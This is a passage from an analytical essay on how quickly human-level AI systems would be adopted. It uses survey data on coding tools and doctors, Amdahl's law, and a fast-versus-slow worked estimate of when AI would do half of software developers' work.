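An average score is not enough to compare errors. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. For example, two systems might each process 90 percent of invoices correctly, but the first always fails with one of ten kinds of invoice, while the second fails at random. A firm can safely give the first system the other nine kinds, but it has to check everything the second one does. Reluctance to use the second system is therefore a response to missing ability, even though its average score is just as good.

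ChatGPT's reasoning models are a fairly clear case of slow adoption. In a September 2025 reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI introduced the models, less than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Limits on free accounts explain some of this, but use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. Contrary to Patel's view, people had been ignoring an ability they could select from a menu, though OpenAI then removed much of the delay by redesigning the product.

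### The test applied to software development

In early 2026, Gergely Orosz's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* reported on the tools used by 906 readers of his newsletter. At the smallest firms, 75 percent used Claude Code, which was about nine months old. At the largest, more people used GitHub Copilot, an older Microsoft tool, than Claude Code. COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot* gives Copilot's share as 56 percent at firms with over 10,000 employees. Orosz suspects that many large firms hadn't yet approved Claude Code. Claude Code use was also lower where fewer people felt free to experiment with tools.

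This looks like slow adoption, because the product is the same everywhere, but Copilot also offers Anthropic's models, and some very large firms have built their own agents. Among Orosz's readers, 95 percent used some AI tool every week, though they are probably keener on new tools than most programmers. The survey therefore suggests that large firms were months behind with the newest tool, as Amodei says, but not that they were working without AI.

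Orosz's *Deepdive* (2026) describes how ten companies chose their AI tools. Executives at one company were uncomfortable about paying $65 a month for each developer instead of $40. The difference is $300 a year, which a programmer would earn in a few hours, so the executives presumably doubted that the better tool would save even that much time. They would hardly hesitate over $300 for a system that could do the whole job, so this kind of delay should shrink as AI improves. Other companies had different concerns. A travel company worried about becoming dependent on one supplier, and a technology company with 2,000 employees said security was its biggest challenge. More capable AI wouldn't remove the concern about security, and might increase it.

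Public software projects have fewer barriers to adoption because their owners don't need a legal department's approval. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites research showing that only about 29 percent of the repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Corporate procedures can't explain why most of the others hadn't, though many repositories are probably small or abandoned.

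A METR trial gives stronger evidence that AI tools lacked ability. Programmers with access to the tools thought they were working 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer, as Quartz (2026) recounts. No approval process delayed their use of the tools. METR later found signs of a speedup with newer tools, but considered the evidence unreliable.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closest to the comparison before and after an upgrade. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The 180 percent rise in coding activity mentioned earlier combines the effects of three kinds of tool. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to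 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The gains also followed the launches of major new models, so the tools' abilities had been a real limit on writing code.

Finished releases rose by only 10 percent with the first kind of tool and 30 percent with all three. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25. With that value and equal weights, the production function used earlier for AI research implies that even unlimited AI-written code would raise output at the next stage by only 26 percent.

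This bottleneck counts as missing ability if people still do the later work because agents' code is too unreliable to release without a check. A better model could then remove it, but not if firms would insist on human review however good the code was. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) take the second view in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They describe the job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI has compressed the middle layer, writing code, which took 9 to 61 percent of developers' time in earlier studies. People still decide what to build and answer for the result, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they will keep doing so even if models improve, partly because society can and should insist on it.

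But today's human checks also serve a technical purpose. In one collection of programming sessions, only 44 percent of the code agents produced survived into what users saved, and largely unsupervised code introduced security flaws at nine times the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32 percent less often than human ones. These results are compatible because programmers discard a lot of bad code before saving their work. A human-level system could, by definition, check code as well as a human reviewer. Firms might still want a person to be accountable, but we can't tell from today's software teams how much human work firms would keep for that purpose.

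Narayanan and Kapoor also point to employment. New York asks firms that announce mass layoffs whether AI was involved, and by late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms may prefer to hire fewer people rather than lay workers off, and the essay cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI has slowed software employment growth by about 3 percentage points a year. Either way, Patel would expect few layoffs from systems that can't yet do the whole job.

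### The test applied to medicine

Medicine has many of the barriers to adoption that software lacks. The law limits who may prescribe drugs, regulators control medical devices, and injured patients can sue. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey which found that most doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

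Errors do much more harm in diagnosis than in transcription. But a chatbot's second opinion leaves the decision with the doctor and needs no licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a sensible use because even an unreliable system can catch mistakes. Licensing therefore can't explain why 88 percent of doctors didn't ask a chatbot for a second opinion. Chatbots improved considerably between the two surveys while use hardly changed, which suggests slow adoption, though doctors may also have tried them and found them unhelpful. Both surveys predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what doctors would do with a system as good as a specialist.

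The EU has postponed the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026), so new rules aren't yet the main obstacle in Europe. Hospitals there still face older laws on devices and liability, and some may be preparing for the new requirements. A good test would put the same diagnostic system into hospitals with different liability rules and measure its errors on ordinary patients. If its use depended much more on the rules than on its error rate, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

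### Delays that AI could and couldn't shorten

A human-level system could do most of the technical work needed for a firm to adopt it. It could write and test the software that links it to old databases, and fix what broke. It could learn a job by reading the firm's records and questioning the staff, then teach them how to work with it. It could also draft contracts and answer a security department's questions overnight.

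The time saved depends on how much of the delay is work the system can speed up. Suppose that introducing a system takes 24 months, with 18 for technical work and training and 6 for approvals. If the system makes the technical work and training ten times faster, the total falls to 7.8 months. If approvals take 18 months and the rest takes 6, the total falls only to 18.6 months. Computer scientists call this principle Amdahl's law. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei applied it to jobs in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 percent.

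Licensing laws can change only as fast as legislators and professional bodies allow, but a licensed person could sign off on the AI's work in the meantime. If a doctor now spends 20 minutes on a case and could check the AI's work in 4, she could handle five times as many cases. If checking takes 15 minutes, she could handle only a third more.

Liability takes time to settle because insurers normally base prices on past claims, and a new system has none. A developer could shorten this delay by agreeing to pay for the system's mistakes. Delays from physical equipment are harder to shorten, because a system can design a laboratory in a day but people still have to build it.

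Trials of new drugs have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, so a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Better AI could choose more promising drugs, so that fewer trials would fail, but it couldn't shorten those five years. Amodei notes that COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after its first vaccine.

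The least predictable delay is getting people's consent. Patients may want a human doctor, employees may refuse to let a system read their messages, and voters may object to AI judges. People might accept a very capable system because it works well, or they might be alarmed by how capable it is.

New firms could avoid many of these delays, just as new factories adopted electricity before old ones. A founder with a hundred AI workers has no middle managers to persuade and no old software to connect. If she can offer customers the same service for much less, established firms will have to adopt AI too or shrink. This should work well in advertising or software, but less well in medicine, where a new clinic needs the same licences as an old one.

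### A worked range for software developers

The following calculation estimates how long after going on sale a human-level system would be doing half the work that American software developers do now. It assumes that the system does the work as well as they do, costs less than their wages and has enough chips, that the total amount of work stays the same, and that no new law interferes. On the earlier central estimate, a one-gigawatt data center would have enough chips, because it could supply the equivalent of 2.9 million full-time workers and the country has fewer than two million software developers.

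Suppose small firms do a quarter of the work, large ordinary firms do half, and banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations do the last quarter. Each firm waits for approval, then hands work over to AI at a steady rate until it has given up the largest share it is willing to. All these numbers are guesses. The fast case is based on Amodei's remark that large firms are many months behind, and the slow case allows years for approval and reorganisation.

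| Assumption | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Wait 1 month, hand over during the next 6 | Wait 6 months, hand over during the next 24 |
| Large ordinary firms | Wait 4 months, hand over during the next 12 | Wait 18 months, hand over during the next 48 |
| Regulated organisations | Wait 12 months, hand over during the next 12 | Wait 36 months, hand over during the next 60 |
| Largest share of work handed over | 90% | 70% |
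| **Result: the system does half of all the work** | **After 11 months** | **After 55 months** |

In the fast case, small firms have finished by month 11 and account for 22.5 percentage points of the total. Large ordinary firms are about three fifths of the way through and account for the other 27.5. Regulated organisations haven't started.

Doubling every wait in the fast case moves the result only from 11 months to 15. Cutting the maximum share of the work the system does from 90 to 60 percent moves it to 16 months. If that maximum is below 50 percent, the system never does half the work, however quickly firms approve it. Patel expects a human-level system to be able to do the whole job, so he would choose a maximum near 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. If those duties made up 60 percent of a developer's present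 work, human-level AI would do only 40 percent of the work even if every firm in the country adopted it within a year.
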